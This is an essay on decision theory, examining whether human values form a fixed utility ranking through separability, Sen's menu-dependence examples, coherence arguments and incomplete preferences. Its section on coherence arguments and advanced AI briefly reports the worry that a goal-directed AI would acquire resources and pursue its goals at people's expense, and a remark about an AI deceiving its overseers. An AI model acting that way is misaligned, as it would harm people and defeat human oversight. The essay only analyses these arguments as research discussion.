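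A person can rank outcomes without having a separate score for each part of them. Suppose Jonas likes red wine with beef and white wine with fish. He ranks beef with red first, then fish with white, beef with white, and fish with red. The numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, but we can't represent it by adding a score for the food to a score for the wine, because red would have to score higher than white for the beef meals and lower for the fish meals. Addition does work if we divide his wants differently, giving a meal 2 points if the wine suits the food and 1 point if it includes beef. The totals are then 3, 2, 1 and 0. Whether we can represent a person's ranking by adding scores for separate wants therefore depends partly on how we divide those wants.

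Asking about each want on its own can also mislead. In another of Weirich's examples, less pepper tastes better when a diner tastes it alone, but two dashes taste better than one on either a carrot salad or a beet salad. The diner prefers more pepper on both salads, but asking about pepper alone would give the wrong answer.

Choices under risk provide a stricter test. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 2013) considers an agent who assigns 5 to being healthy and wealthy, 2 to being only healthy, 1 to being only wealthy and 0 to being neither. Adding separate scores of 2 for health and 1 for wealth would reproduce this order. But consider two lotteries that each give a 50 per cent chance of health and a 50 per cent chance of wealth. One makes all four combinations equally likely and has an expected utility of 2. The other gives both or neither with equal probability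 and has an expected utility of 2.5. If utility were a sum of separate scores, the lotteries would tie, because only the chance of each good would matter. This agent prefers the second because it values having both together. Adding 1 to each utility leaves the agent's preferences unchanged and gives 6, 3, 2 and 1. On this scale the two values combine by multiplication, since health triples the utility and wealth doubles it.

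Some ways of combining wants do not produce a ranking. Suppose Marta compares holidays two at a time and prefers whichever does better on more of her three wants: sunshine, quiet and low cost. Greece is the sunniest, followed by Norway and then home. Norway is the quietest, followed by home and then Greece. Home is the cheapest, followed by Greece and then Norway. Greece therefore beats Norway on sunshine and cost, Norway beats home on sunshine and quiet, and home beats Greece on quiet and cost. Each want ranks the three holidays, but Marta's method of combining them produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

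Separable wants also make a utility function much easier to write down. Twenty yes-or-no features can combine in 1,048,576 ways, and without any structure each combination may need its own number. Twenty scores are enough if the features contribute separately, or ten tables of four numbers if they interact only in ten pairs, like the food and wine. Bacchus and Grove draw such interactions as a graph that shows how the utility function splits into smaller functions. A collection of wants can therefore specify a utility function compactly, provided a consistent rule combines them.

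### What a vault would have to contain

Three booking programs might use different methods to choose among the same twenty holidays. The first stores a number for each holiday. The second stores all 190 pairwise comparisons and no numbers. The third stores nothing about the holidays and works out which is better from their sunshine and price each time it chooses. If all three make the same choices, the same utility functions represent them, although only the first stores a value for each outcome. We cannot tell the programs apart by their choices among these twenty holidays. Adding a new holiday might identify the third program, because it can rank the holiday immediately, while the other two need someone to add an entry.

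The word "vault" also suggests a stock of something. Pleasure in Bentham's sense might accumulate, but utility in the theorems does not. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, so adding 50 to all of Marta's numbers does not give her more of anything. She can't save utility by staying at home this year and use it next summer. If a week in Greece leaves her tired of the sun, she may rank a second sunny week lower, but she has not used up part of a reserve.

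We also cannot recover a hidden function from choices without assuming something about its form. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A sensible explanation is that she values apples somewhat more, but a function that assigns 1 only to this exact sequence of purchases also makes her behaviour optimal. They add that some functions would take too long to evaluate. A person could have a definite preference for road networks that allow a cheap round trip through every city, but finding out whether a large network does so may require an enormous amount of computation, so she could not simply look up the answer.

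An engineer can build an artificial agent with an explicit goal function, and the machine's design is then the evidence that it carries its values as a fixed store. *Utility*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, uses the word for such a goal, held by an artificial agent with a quantitative notion of how much better one outcome is than another. The entry also allows that agents with limited computing power may be unable to reach full coherence.

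An agent with a fixed store of values could still change its choices. *Distinctions when discussing utility functions*, an online post about terminology, distinguishes a "terminal" utility function, which describes an agent's ultimate values, from a "proximal" one, which describes its preferences over particular actions or states of the world. Marta might stop preferring to book Greece when she hears about a ferry strike, even though her ultimate values stay the same. The distinction leaves open whether those values would last.

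### Description or mental state

Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the view that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena even though, like electrons, they cannot be observed directly. Behaviourists instead treat them as ways of redescribing what people do. But Dietrich and List also reject the radical view that economists should explain behaviour by brain processes. For them, "Marta prefers Greece" can be a true psychological explanation even if no neuroscientist ever finds a group of neurons that encodes it.

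*Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* replies that there is no sharp line between the two camps. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes. The paper argues that their hypotheses reduce to hypotheses about which inputs produce which outputs, which a behaviourist can accept. If this is right, the dispute is smaller than it looks, but it does not disappear, because the three booking programs work differently even though they produce the same outputs for the same twenty holidays.

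Realism about preferences also differs from realism about utilities. The philosopher Daniel Hausman regards a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgment that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. On his view, Marta's preference is a mental state that helps explain her choice, while the utility number is only an index of that preference. *Practical Reason and the Economic Account of Choice* (Anderson 2016) draws on Hausman and likewise treats preference as basic, deriving value from it. On this account, Marta does not have to work out what Greece and Norway are worth before she compares them. Anderson uses this to answer critics who doubt that people can compare any two options, since many of these critics assume that a comparison requires prior judgments of value.

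Weirich defines utility by the strength of a person's desires. Preferring what one desires more is then a norm of rationality that a person can violate. Marta might desire Greece more strongly and still prefer Norway. On this definition, "she preferred Greece because its utility was higher" is a real explanation that could be false.

This view requires a measure of desire that is independent of preference, and Meacham and Weisberg's objection implies that the representation theorems cannot provide one. The realist reading, which Okasha favours for describing people, therefore needs separate psychological evidence. The claim that values are a fixed store needs still more evidence, because Marta's desire for Greece could have a real, measurable strength and yet form only when a friend asks her where she wants to go.

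### Values that conflict

A more radical objection is that human values are not an ordered set. People hold contradictory values whose balance shifts, and what looks like a settled preference may only reflect the current balance. Suppose Marta stays at home because she dreads flying, though she longs to travel, while Jonas stays at home because travel does not interest him. They make the same choice, but if a new railway line opened, Marta would go abroad and Jonas would still stay at home.

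This example counts against reading values directly from a few choices, but it does not rule out a ranking. Marta can rank Greece by train above home, and home above Greece by plane. The same reply applies to a 1973 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man who seemed to need help. Of those with time to spare, 63 per cent helped, compared with 10 per cent of those in a hurry. A student might consistently rank helping above walking on, and being punctual above helping. But if we know only that he values helping people, we cannot predict what he will do, because we don't know how much lateness he will accept to help.

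Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, argues that the problem is treating preferences as units "with no internal structure". He describes a task in which children point at one of two trays of treats, knowing that they will receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get only two. Their choices suggest that they prefer fewer treats, but it is more likely that they cannot stop themselves from pointing at what they want. An economist can call this an error, but only by knowing something about the children beyond their choices. Addiction is a harder case, because an addict may want a drug and also want not to want it, and neither desire is a mistake of this kind.

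Even the strength of desire may be ambiguous. Sotala cites research by Kent Berridge that distinguishes wanting something from liking it. The two involve different neural processes, and an intervention can suppress one without affecting the other. Anyone who claims that utility measures a real mental quantity therefore has to specify whether it is wanting or liking. Sotala focuses on liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion, but he calls this choice a preliminary conjecture.

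On his own account, values are concepts that group situations in which a person has received rewards, and that carry a positive or negative feeling. The feeling depends on context. Rats usually dislike very salty food, but when they lack salt they start to want it, even before they have tasted it in that condition. A person walking alone at night may suddenly find a familiar route unpleasant. The brain seems to recompute the value of the salt or the route, which fits badly with a store that holds one number for each. A store could instead hold a formula with inputs such as hunger and fear, but Marta's choices would then depend on a calculation made at the time as well as on what she had stored.

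Sotala sees no theoretical reason to expect such values to yield consistent preference orderings. He quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who observes that abortion may feel wrong when a person thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She may reason about the conflict until one side feels right, and the intuitions on the losing side may then weaken. If those intuitions also matter for another dilemma, the order in which she considers the two dilemmas could determine her conclusions about both. This is a bigger problem for a fixed ranking than Marta's fear of flying, because the same starting values could lead to several rankings. The account is still speculative. Sotala acknowledges that it is not specific enough to yield new predictions and does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires.

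### The reasons behind a preference

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even if Marta settled these conflicts and had a complete ranking, it would leave out much of what we mean by her values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it conveys only that one option is better than another. "Thick" concepts such as beauty, humour and health both describe and evaluate. In their view, people construct preferences from such concepts and from reasons, so a model that contains only the preferences gives little guidance about options the person has never considered.

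A natural repair is to reverse the usual reading of the theorems and let a utility function generate preferences. The function could score each option on honesty, helpfulness and beauty, then combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this approach but find it insufficient. It assumes that people can always trade their values off against each other, and it gives no justification for the trade-offs. It also makes the inputs look simpler than they are. Judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to achieve and whether the action contributed to it, and judging whether a research paper is novel requires knowing what other researchers have already done.

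They propose to model decisions in three stages instead. For example, a person might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She first evaluates each option separately for freedom and for security. She then weighs these evaluations against each other in a way that depends on the context, and she may fail to reach a verdict. Finally, she acts on whatever preferences she has formed. The model keeps her values distinct, as in the basket picture, and adds the process that combines them. It also allows for something like a store, since with experience she may save the results of earlier evaluations and act from habit. What she stores would then be a by-product of her values, and could become outdated when her reasons changed.

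Defenders of utility functions can reply that a function may be as complicated as the values it describes. It assigns one number to each outcome, but that number can depend on many considerations and how they interact. Similarly, a house has one price even though buyers care about many things. The reply is correct, at least about the shape of a ranking. Jonas's utility function represents his taste in wine even though it has no separate score for wine.

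Utility functions are less successful at representing reasons. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) says that they have no place for justifications "without impractically large state spaces". One of its examples is a person who prioritizes health so that she can be present for her children. In ordinary circumstances, she and someone who values health for its own sake both prefer being healthy to being ill. They may disagree about a job at sea that would keep them fit but away from home, so a ranking that includes enough unusual outcomes can show the difference. But thirty yes-or-no features already produce more than a billion outcomes, and nobody will ever choose between most of them. Unless the features can be valued separately, the function can express the reason only through a vast number of comparisons.

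Even a complete ranking of outcomes may leave out some of the reasons behind it. Two people could rank every outcome identically, one because she accepts a general principle and the other because he was brought up that way. A good argument against the principle might change her ranking but not his. A utility function describes each person's current ranking, but not how it would respond to argument.

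### Thick models of value

This dispute matters in practice to researchers trying to align AI systems with human values, because many of their methods learn from people's preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, annotated 94 papers in the field and found that most do not define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, questions the assumption that preferences are concrete manifestations of values. A method may still work without a definition of values, but it is harder to say what success would be.

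Edelman and colleagues want to replace bare preferences with what they call thick models of value. They argue that a preference ordering mixes values with everything else that influences choice, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. If a person puts her career before her relationships, her choices don't reveal whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. They also consider plain text inadequate, because an instruction such as "be helpful" does not settle whether to give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and people who write down their values often write political slogans.

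A thick model restricts what can count as a value, much as a grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without prescribing which values people should hold. It might admit only criteria that are part of living well, and exclude those that merely serve some further end, such as acquiring wealth. It might require a link to situations in which people actually relied on the value, or an account of what the value is good for. Or it might test whether a new value improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. This last test also suggests a way to handle conflicts between values. If honesty conflicts with tact, a broader value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should come first. The explanation partly serves the purpose of numerical weights in a sum, and it can also guide decisions in cases the weights were not designed to cover.

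The best-developed example they describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants say what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, for instance whether it is kind or supportive. A survey of their preferences about which recommendation is better would probably divide them into two camps. Klingefjord and colleagues define values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental".

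The obvious difficulty with thick models is that someone has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to clean up preferences, for example by asking what people would want with full information, because these rely on outside judgments about what to correct, but thick models rely on outside judgments too. Edelman and colleagues answer that this is unavoidable because there are infinitely many comparisons one could ask about, and choosing among them already requires a theory of what matters. They are right that some theory is necessary, but we still have to decide which one to adopt, and a bad one could lead us to dismiss a person's real concern as a passing taste. Their comparison of the approaches also lists thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few existing implementations.

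Thick models and utility functions can be compatible. If a person's reasons lead her to rank a finite set of responses, a utility function can represent that ranking, however rich her reasoning. But if her reasons leave two responses unranked, adding detail to the function will not make it represent her preferences.

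## How finely outcomes must be described

Suppose a dinner guest would like an apple but politely takes nothing if only one is left in the basket. If there are two, she takes one. The economist Amartya Sen devised this example, and Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, set out which conditions of rational choice it violates. Call taking nothing x, one apple y and the other apple z. From x and y she chooses x, but from x, y and z she chooses y. Adding z reverses her choice between x and y, even though she never takes z. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference. It also violates condition α, which requires that an option chosen from a menu also be chosen from any subset of that menu that contains it. No ranking of x, y and z fits both choices, because the first requires x ≻ y and the second requires y ≻ x.

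The obvious fix is to include manners in the descriptions of the outcomes. If "the last apple" gets 0, "nothing" gets 1 and "an apple, with another left" gets 2, the guest chooses the outcome with the higher number both times. Whether this seems natural depends on what people are thought to rank. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists commonly treat preferences as rankings of bundles of goods, while most philosophers treat them as rankings of propositions. The proposition "I take the last apple" includes the detail that matters for manners, which a bundle described only as one apple leaves out.

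In Sen's second example, a man accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. Here he learns something about his host from the menu. Bossert and Suzumura point out that "tea" covers two possible outcomes, tea in a house where people take cocaine and tea in a house that is presumably free of it. Suppose he assigns a utility of 10 to tea in a cocaine-free house, 6 to staying at home, 2 to tea in a house with cocaine and 0 to taking cocaine. If he thinks the house is 90 per cent likely to be free of cocaine, tea has an expected utility of 9.2 and he goes. Once he hears the offer, he believes the house has cocaine, so tea is worth only 2 and he stays at home, although his ranking of outcomes is unchanged.

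Bossert and Suzumura propose a way to handle the apple example without redescribing the outcomes. They record the norm separately, as a list of pairs, each containing a menu and an option one may not take from it. The guest then only has to like what she chooses at least as much as everything else the norm permits. Since the norm forbids taking the only apple, leaving it does not show that she prefers having none, and a ranking that puts an apple above no apple fits both her choices. This may describe her better, since she wants the apple and only manners stop her. But we cannot tell from her choices alone whether politeness is one of the things she values or a limit on how she pursues them.

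More broadly, Sen (1993) argues in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that the idea of internal consistency is "essentially confused", because we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. Both repairs for the apples example rely on such outside information, since we have to know about the guest's manners before we can describe the outcomes or list the prohibitions.

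### How any behaviour can maximise utility

If manners can be part of an outcome's description, so can anything else. Suppose Jonas takes an apple on some evenings and nothing on others, for no reason anyone can name. We could describe his options as "an apple on Monday", "nothing on Monday", "an apple on Tuesday" and so on, and say that he prefers whatever he took. Each outcome then appears in only one choice, so his choices cannot conflict.

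Bossert and Suzumura's repair has the same weakness if we can list any prohibitions we like. We could forbid everything Jonas did not take and say that he is indifferent among all the options. Their formal model allows any list, but they do not claim that every list is a sensible norm.

The general construction treats each outcome as a complete history, including everything the agent does. It assigns a utility of 1 to the history the agent produces and 0 to every other history. The agent has then maximised utility, whatever it did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* uses this reasoning to conclude that any behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences.

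A machine that presses a red or a blue button three times has eight possible histories. If it presses red, red and blue, we can write a utility function that gives that history 1 and the other seven 0. We can do this even if the machine tosses a coin before each press. But we can only write the function after seeing the presses, and it doesn't predict the fourth. A function that gives 1 to the history that continues with red fits the first three presses as well as one that gives 1 to the history that continues with blue.

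A variant also covers what the agent would have done in circumstances that never arose. It awards one point for each step at which the agent follows its policy, the rule that determines its action after every possible past. If every run lasts equally long, following the policy earns the highest possible total however the environment responds. But if some runs end early, the agent might earn more by breaking the policy once to prolong the run. Awarding no points after the first time it breaks the policy prevents this.

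Completeness and transitivity are conditions on preferences over a list of outcomes, and someone has to decide what goes on the list. If outcomes can be described as finely as we like, the representation theorems remain true, but their axioms do not rule out any behaviour we could observe.

### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Sen's guest can rationally care about leaving an apple for someone else, so she faces different outcomes and her choices are consistent. Caring whether one eats an apple on a Monday or a Tuesday is presumably not rational, so Jonas's evenings offer the same outcomes and his choices conflict.

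Broome's rule lets the axioms rule out some preferences again, but it requires us to judge what it is rational to care about before we can ask whether someone's preferences are transitive. Many decision theorists follow David Hume in declining to judge people's ends. Broome accepts that his rule requires such a judgment. He argues that if the Humeans refuse to make one, consistency requirements rule nothing out, and they cannot call any pattern of preferences irrational.

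James Dreier agrees that unlimited detail makes the axioms trivial, but he limits the detail to distinctions the agent herself makes. We can ask the guest whether she was distinguishing between the last apple and one of two. If she was not, she has been inconsistent. Philip Pettit similarly holds that people want things because of their properties, so two outcomes count as different when they differ in a property that matters to the person.

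The approaches disagree about strange tastes. Suppose Marta picks Greece when the brochures are blue and Norway when they are green. On Broome's rule, she contradicts herself unless it is reasonable to care about the colour of a brochure. On Dreier's or Pettit's approach, we have to find out whether she cares about it. If the pattern surprises her, her choices are inconsistent by her own standards. If she does care about the colour, her ranking is odd but may be stable.

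To judge whether someone's values form a fixed ranking, it seems better to rely on that person's own concerns. Under Broome's rule, Marta would count as inconsistent merely for caring about something silly. Relying on her concerns doesn't excuse every apparent inconsistency, because a real concern should also affect her other choices. If Marta cares about blue brochures, she should be willing to walk a little further to a travel agent that has them.

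The approach is hard to apply, though. Dreier accepts that behaviour alone can never prove someone's preferences intransitive, because people choose at different times and the options always differ in some way. We therefore have to rely partly on the reasons people give, and they may invent a distinction only after someone points out a conflict. The same difficulty arises when people explain away cyclic preferences by redescribing the options.

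### Combinations that cannot occur

Detailed descriptions also create pairs of outcomes that can never be offered together. The guest never chooses between "the last apple" and "an apple, with another left" because the two never appear in the same basket. A complete ranking must still compare them.

This causes more trouble for Savage's theorem, because its proof requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world. The proof also uses constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, to compare outcomes with each other. These requirements are harmless if the outcomes are "Greece" and "home", because we can at least imagine a week in Greece whether or not the ferry workers strike.

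Suppose Marta's feelings matter, so we include them in the outcomes. If there is a strike, she is either stranded in Greece or at home, glad to have missed the strike. If there is no strike, she either enjoys Greece or sits at home regretting that she did not go. There are 4² = 16 ways to assign these four outcomes to the two states. But each outcome can occur in only one state, so only four of the assignments are possible, and none gives the same outcome in both states. Savage's theorem requires Marta to have preferences over all 16, including those in which she is "at home, glad to have missed the strike" when there was no strike.

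The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has a similar problem, because it requires preferences over all lotteries. Suppose we explain someone's choices by distinguishing ordinary "nothing" from "nothing, after an 80 per cent chance of winning". No lottery can give the second outcome for certain, since the person would then have had no chance of winning. The added detail makes the choices consistent, but it rules out some of the lotteries the theorem uses to derive utilities.

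One can reply that people have preferences about impossible things. Marta might wish she could visit ancient Athens, for example. But it is much harder to say what she would be comparing when an outcome's description contradicts the state in which it is supposed to occur. Economists who define preference by choice also cannot give this reply, because nobody can choose an impossible act.

Richard Jeffrey's theory avoids these combinations because it ranks propositions and doesn't require every outcome to be possible in every state. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, notes that Jeffrey's theory, unlike Savage's, is also partition invariant, which means that dividing the possibilities differently never changes the value of an act. Suppose Marta gives a week in Greece a value of 10 if the ferries run and 0 if they do not, and thinks a strike 20 per cent likely.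 The trip is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If we split the case where the ferries run into sunny weather, with a probability of 60 per cent and a value of 12, and cloudy weather, with a probability of 20 per cent and a value of 4, the trip is worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.2 × 4, which is still 8.

Preferences determine probabilities and utilities less precisely in Jeffrey's theory than in Savage's. Jeffrey's theory also leaves the earlier problem unsolved. Marta can use it to calculate the value of a trip from the values of its finer possibilities, but it doesn't limit which differences between those possibilities may affect their values.

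### Does "maximises utility" predict anything?

The same dispute appears in writing about advanced AI. Some researchers argued that a highly capable system would avoid the losses that incoherent preferences can cause, and would therefore look to us like a maximiser of expected utility. They worried that such a maximiser would pursue its goals at our expense, for example by acquiring resources. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this worry does not follow from the argument, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories, including behaviour that does not aim at a goal.

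Shah gives the example of a robot that only twitches, which could be built by connecting motors to a random number generator. The robot isn't trying to twitch as often as possible, which might give it a reason to protect its power supply. Its behaviour still perfectly maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does and 0 to everything else. Knowing only that the robot "maximises a utility function" therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do.

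One reply is to restrict what utility can depend on. Suppose a booking program's utility depends only on which holiday it ends up with and how much money is left, and always increases with money. It will never pay 5 euros to exchange Greece for Norway and another 5 to change back. It will book a room through the cheaper of two websites, and switch if a third offers the same room for less. None of these predictions follow if utility can depend on complete histories, because the program might value the exchanges themselves.

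Shah agrees that such restrictions make a difference, but asks what justifies them. The theorems do not, so the argument needs a further premise about how people build the system. This premise is often plausible, because developers commonly train AI systems by scoring the results of the systems' actions, which tends to eliminate strategies that waste effort going in circles. But the prediction then depends on facts about training as well as on the mathematics of utility.

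The restriction can also be too strict. If utility depends only on the state of the world at one moment, it leaves out past events that people care about. The week after Marta returns from Greece, her flat may look exactly as it would have if she had stayed at home. An empty fruit basket looks the same whoever took the last apple. A useful restriction has to allow some facts about the past but not all, and deciding which ones raises Broome's question again.

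*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, an online reply to Shah, accepts his logic but focuses on when a utility function is a good model. One could predict a chess program's next move by working through its code on paper, but it is usually easier to ask what one would do to win. A short program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the robot's behaviour just as well as a much longer one that models the whole world and searches for the action with the highest utility. The reply proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour treats it as a maximiser of expected utility. The choice of programming language changes a program's length by only a limited amount.

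A related proposal in the same reply is that a system *seems* goal-directed to someone if that person can best predict it by treating it as a maximiser. Shah answers that an argument from this definition to danger would also apply to laptops. Many people without technical training have no better model of a laptop than that it is pursuing some goal, yet they need not fear that it will take over the world. Another commenter objects that to find out whether a proposed AI system fits the definition, we might have to work out its behaviour in detail, and by then we could probably tell directly whether it would deceive us.

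These replies make "maximises utility" informative, but only by adding a claim about simplicity or ease of prediction. Shah considers that compatible with his argument, since he wanted people to base their concerns about AI on goal-directedness rather than on utility maximisation alone. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with him about how much the original arguments establish. She argues that they imply a force towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such a force could exist even if coherence rules out no behaviour, just as a slope can make a ball more likely to end up in a valley without making any other resting place impossible. Its strength would depend on the preferences a system starts with and on what makes the system become more coherent, and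 we can't infer either from the construction with histories.

### Dividing up the possibilities

People often have to divide up the possibilities themselves, without a theorist to describe the outcomes. Aronowitz argues that how they do this is part of what they value. Her example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes she should keep meat and dairy apart, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" If she asked "spicy or not?" instead, she might choose a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha values a secular life but still values aspects of her religious one.

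Aronowitz develops this idea using reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards how good each action is in each state. The states and actions that the agent distinguishes make up its state space. In Sen's apple example, suppose that one basket in four contains a single apple. A program gets a reward of 1 for taking an apple when another is left, −1 for taking the last one and 0 for taking nothing. If it distinguishes the two kinds of basket, it learns to leave the last apple. If it does not, it learns only the average reward for taking an apple, 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, so it always takes one. The rewards are the same in both cases, so they alone cannot explain the difference in behaviour.

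One objection is that the second program merely has a poor picture of its world. Aronowitz grants that, under certain assumptions, an agent could derive its state space from its explicit values and expectations by making only the distinctions that are worth the effort. Its state space would then reflect its values without adding to them. She argues that people do not meet these assumptions. They also divide events by buildings and places, by who is present and by what they are unsure about, and some of their divisions are left over from beliefs they have given up. Her argument depends on the limits of what people can compute, so it does not apply to ideal agents.

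The example of Masha is only partly convincing. If a friend pointed out her habit and she dropped it without regret, it would be more natural to call it a remnant of her old values than something she still values. But until then the habit would affect what she eats, and an observer who classified her meals only as spicy or mild might find her choices erratic. Aronowitz adds that people probably use several state spaces even within a single choice, for instance by asking themselves a different question when they get stuck. Masha might therefore choose a different lunch depending on which question occurred to her first, even if her explicit values had not changed.

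## Options that cannot be ranked against each other

Suppose Marta can become an accountant (A) or play in a band (B), and after a lot of thought she prefers neither career. Then the accounting firm raises its offer by 500 euros a year. She would certainly take this better offer (A+) over A, but she still doesn't prefer it to the band. Philosophers use cases like this in the small-improvement argument against completeness:

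1. Marta does not prefer A to B, and she does not prefer B to A.
2. She prefers A+ to A.
3. She does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If she were indifferent between A and B, transitivity and step 2 would imply that she prefers A+ to B, which contradicts step 3.
5. She is therefore not indifferent between A and B. She has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Marta prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. No single utility function can represent these preferences. If a lack of preference meant equal utility, A and A+ would both have the same utility as B, yet A+ would need a higher utility than A. A choice between two equal piles of coins is different, because one extra coin on either pile settles it.

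### Choosing without preferring

*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports a common defence of completeness, that people do eventually choose. If the firm wants an answer by Friday, Marta will give one. But she could make the same choice whether she prefers that option, is indifferent, or cannot rank the options, so an observer has to see how she responds to small improvements to tell which is true.

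In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) says that an agent lacks a preference between two options if it would choose between them at random. On this definition, incomplete preferences are common in everyday life. In his example, someone picks randomly between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

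But someone with a complete ranking and noisy judgments can produce almost the same pattern. Suppose they find it hard to compare pistachio with mint, and adding chocolate chips to the mint raises the share of times they choose it over pistachio from 50 to 52 per cent. They can easily compare mint with and without the chips, so they always make the same choice between those two. To distinguish this person reliably from someone with a real gap in their ranking, we would need to observe nearly ten thousand choices between pistachio and each version of mint.

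Savage avoided the problem by using the relation "is not preferred to", which is automatically complete because nobody prefers A to B and B to A at once. But the same preferences can then violate transitivity. Marta does not prefer A+ to B, or B to A, so transitivity would require that she not prefer A+ to A, but she does.

Data from forced choices also doesn't show which options people were unable to rank. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises the common practice of aligning AI systems with data from people who had to pick one of two answers and could not call them incomparable. It argues that this requirement can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review other reasons to give up the complete ranking, as well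 as techniques for modelling preferences without it.

### What a gap could be

Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. They mostly discuss which option is better rather than which one a person prefers, but each account also suggests a reason for Marta's gap.

Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some valuable options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. A person can then reasonably choose either. He also argues that refusing to compare can be part of valuing something. Many people would not give up a friend's company for money, but they need not think that friendship is worth more than any sum. They may think that anyone willing to put a price on friendship does not understand it.

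Ruth Chang accepts that neither option is better and that they are not equal, but denies that they are incomparable. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she proposes a fourth relation, parity. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad painter, so the two are comparable. A series of painters, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad painter up to Michelangelo. Chang argues that such a small difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Since the small-improvement argument rules out better, worse and equal, she concludes that they are on a par.

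An obvious objection is that similar reasoning would prove that nobody is bald, since losing one hair never makes someone bald. Chang replies that hard comparisons differ from cases of vagueness. If it is unclear whether a man counts as bald, we can settle the matter by arbitrarily deciding how to use the word. But if Marta tossed a coin to decide that the band is better than accountancy, her question would remain unanswered.

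John Broome thinks vagueness is the right explanation. In *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997), he considers what happens as one option gradually improves. If accountancy pays very little, the band is better for Marta, and if it pays a great deal, accountancy is. Between these lies a range of salaries where neither seems better, and the edges of this range are blurred. Suppose that in the middle of the range it is false that either career is better than the other. Near the upper edge, it would then be false that the band is better, but neither true nor false that accountancy is. Broome holds that if one of these claims is more false than its reverse, the reverse is true. Accountancy would therefore be better, and the blurred edge would disappear. He concludes that real incomparability would need sharp edges, and that since we find none, "better" is vague throughout the range. Erik Carlson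 and others reject the principle on which this argument depends.

*Constructive Decision Theory* lists several reasons why a comparison may remain unresolved, including unclear features of the options and a lack of time to work out the answer. Marta may not know which career she would prefer, but that alone does not explain why the raise makes no difference. If she assigned a probability to each way the careers might turn out, they would have equal expected utilities only by coincidence, and 500 euros would break the tie. For ignorance to be the explanation, she must also be unable or unwilling to assign precise probabilities. Ignorance is even less likely to explain the ice cream case, since a person may know both flavours well.

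One test is whether Marta could rank the careers if she learned more. If she only lacks information, a trial month in the band could reveal a ranking that was there all along. If the careers are incomparable or on a par, she could know everything about both and her ranking would still have a gap. If "better" is vague, she could make it precise in many ways, each giving a complete ranking, but nothing makes one of them the correct one.

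### Several utility functions instead of one

Decision theorists can describe incomplete preferences without settling this dispute. Aumann showed in 1962 that if someone's preferences over lotteries satisfy independence and a continuity condition, but not completeness, there is still a utility function that gives L a higher expected utility than M whenever she prefers L to M. The converse fails because the function also ranks pairs that she does not. For example, if it gave A the value 5 and B the value 6, anyone who had only these numbers would wrongly conclude that Marta prefers the band.

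In 2004 Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed how to avoid this loss by using a set of functions. Under similar conditions, L is at least as good as M for the agent exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. She strictly prefers L if at least one of them also gives it a higher expected utility. If some functions give L a higher expected utility and others give M a higher one, her preferences do not rank the two.

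Suppose Marta scores careers for pay and enjoyment but has no exact rate for trading them off. The utility function u₁ gives pay a weight of 0.6 and enjoyment a weight of 0.4, and u₂ reverses these weights.

| Career | Pay | Enjoyment | u₁ | u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant (A) | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Accountant with a raise (A+) | 8.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 5.2 |
| Band (B) | 3 | 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
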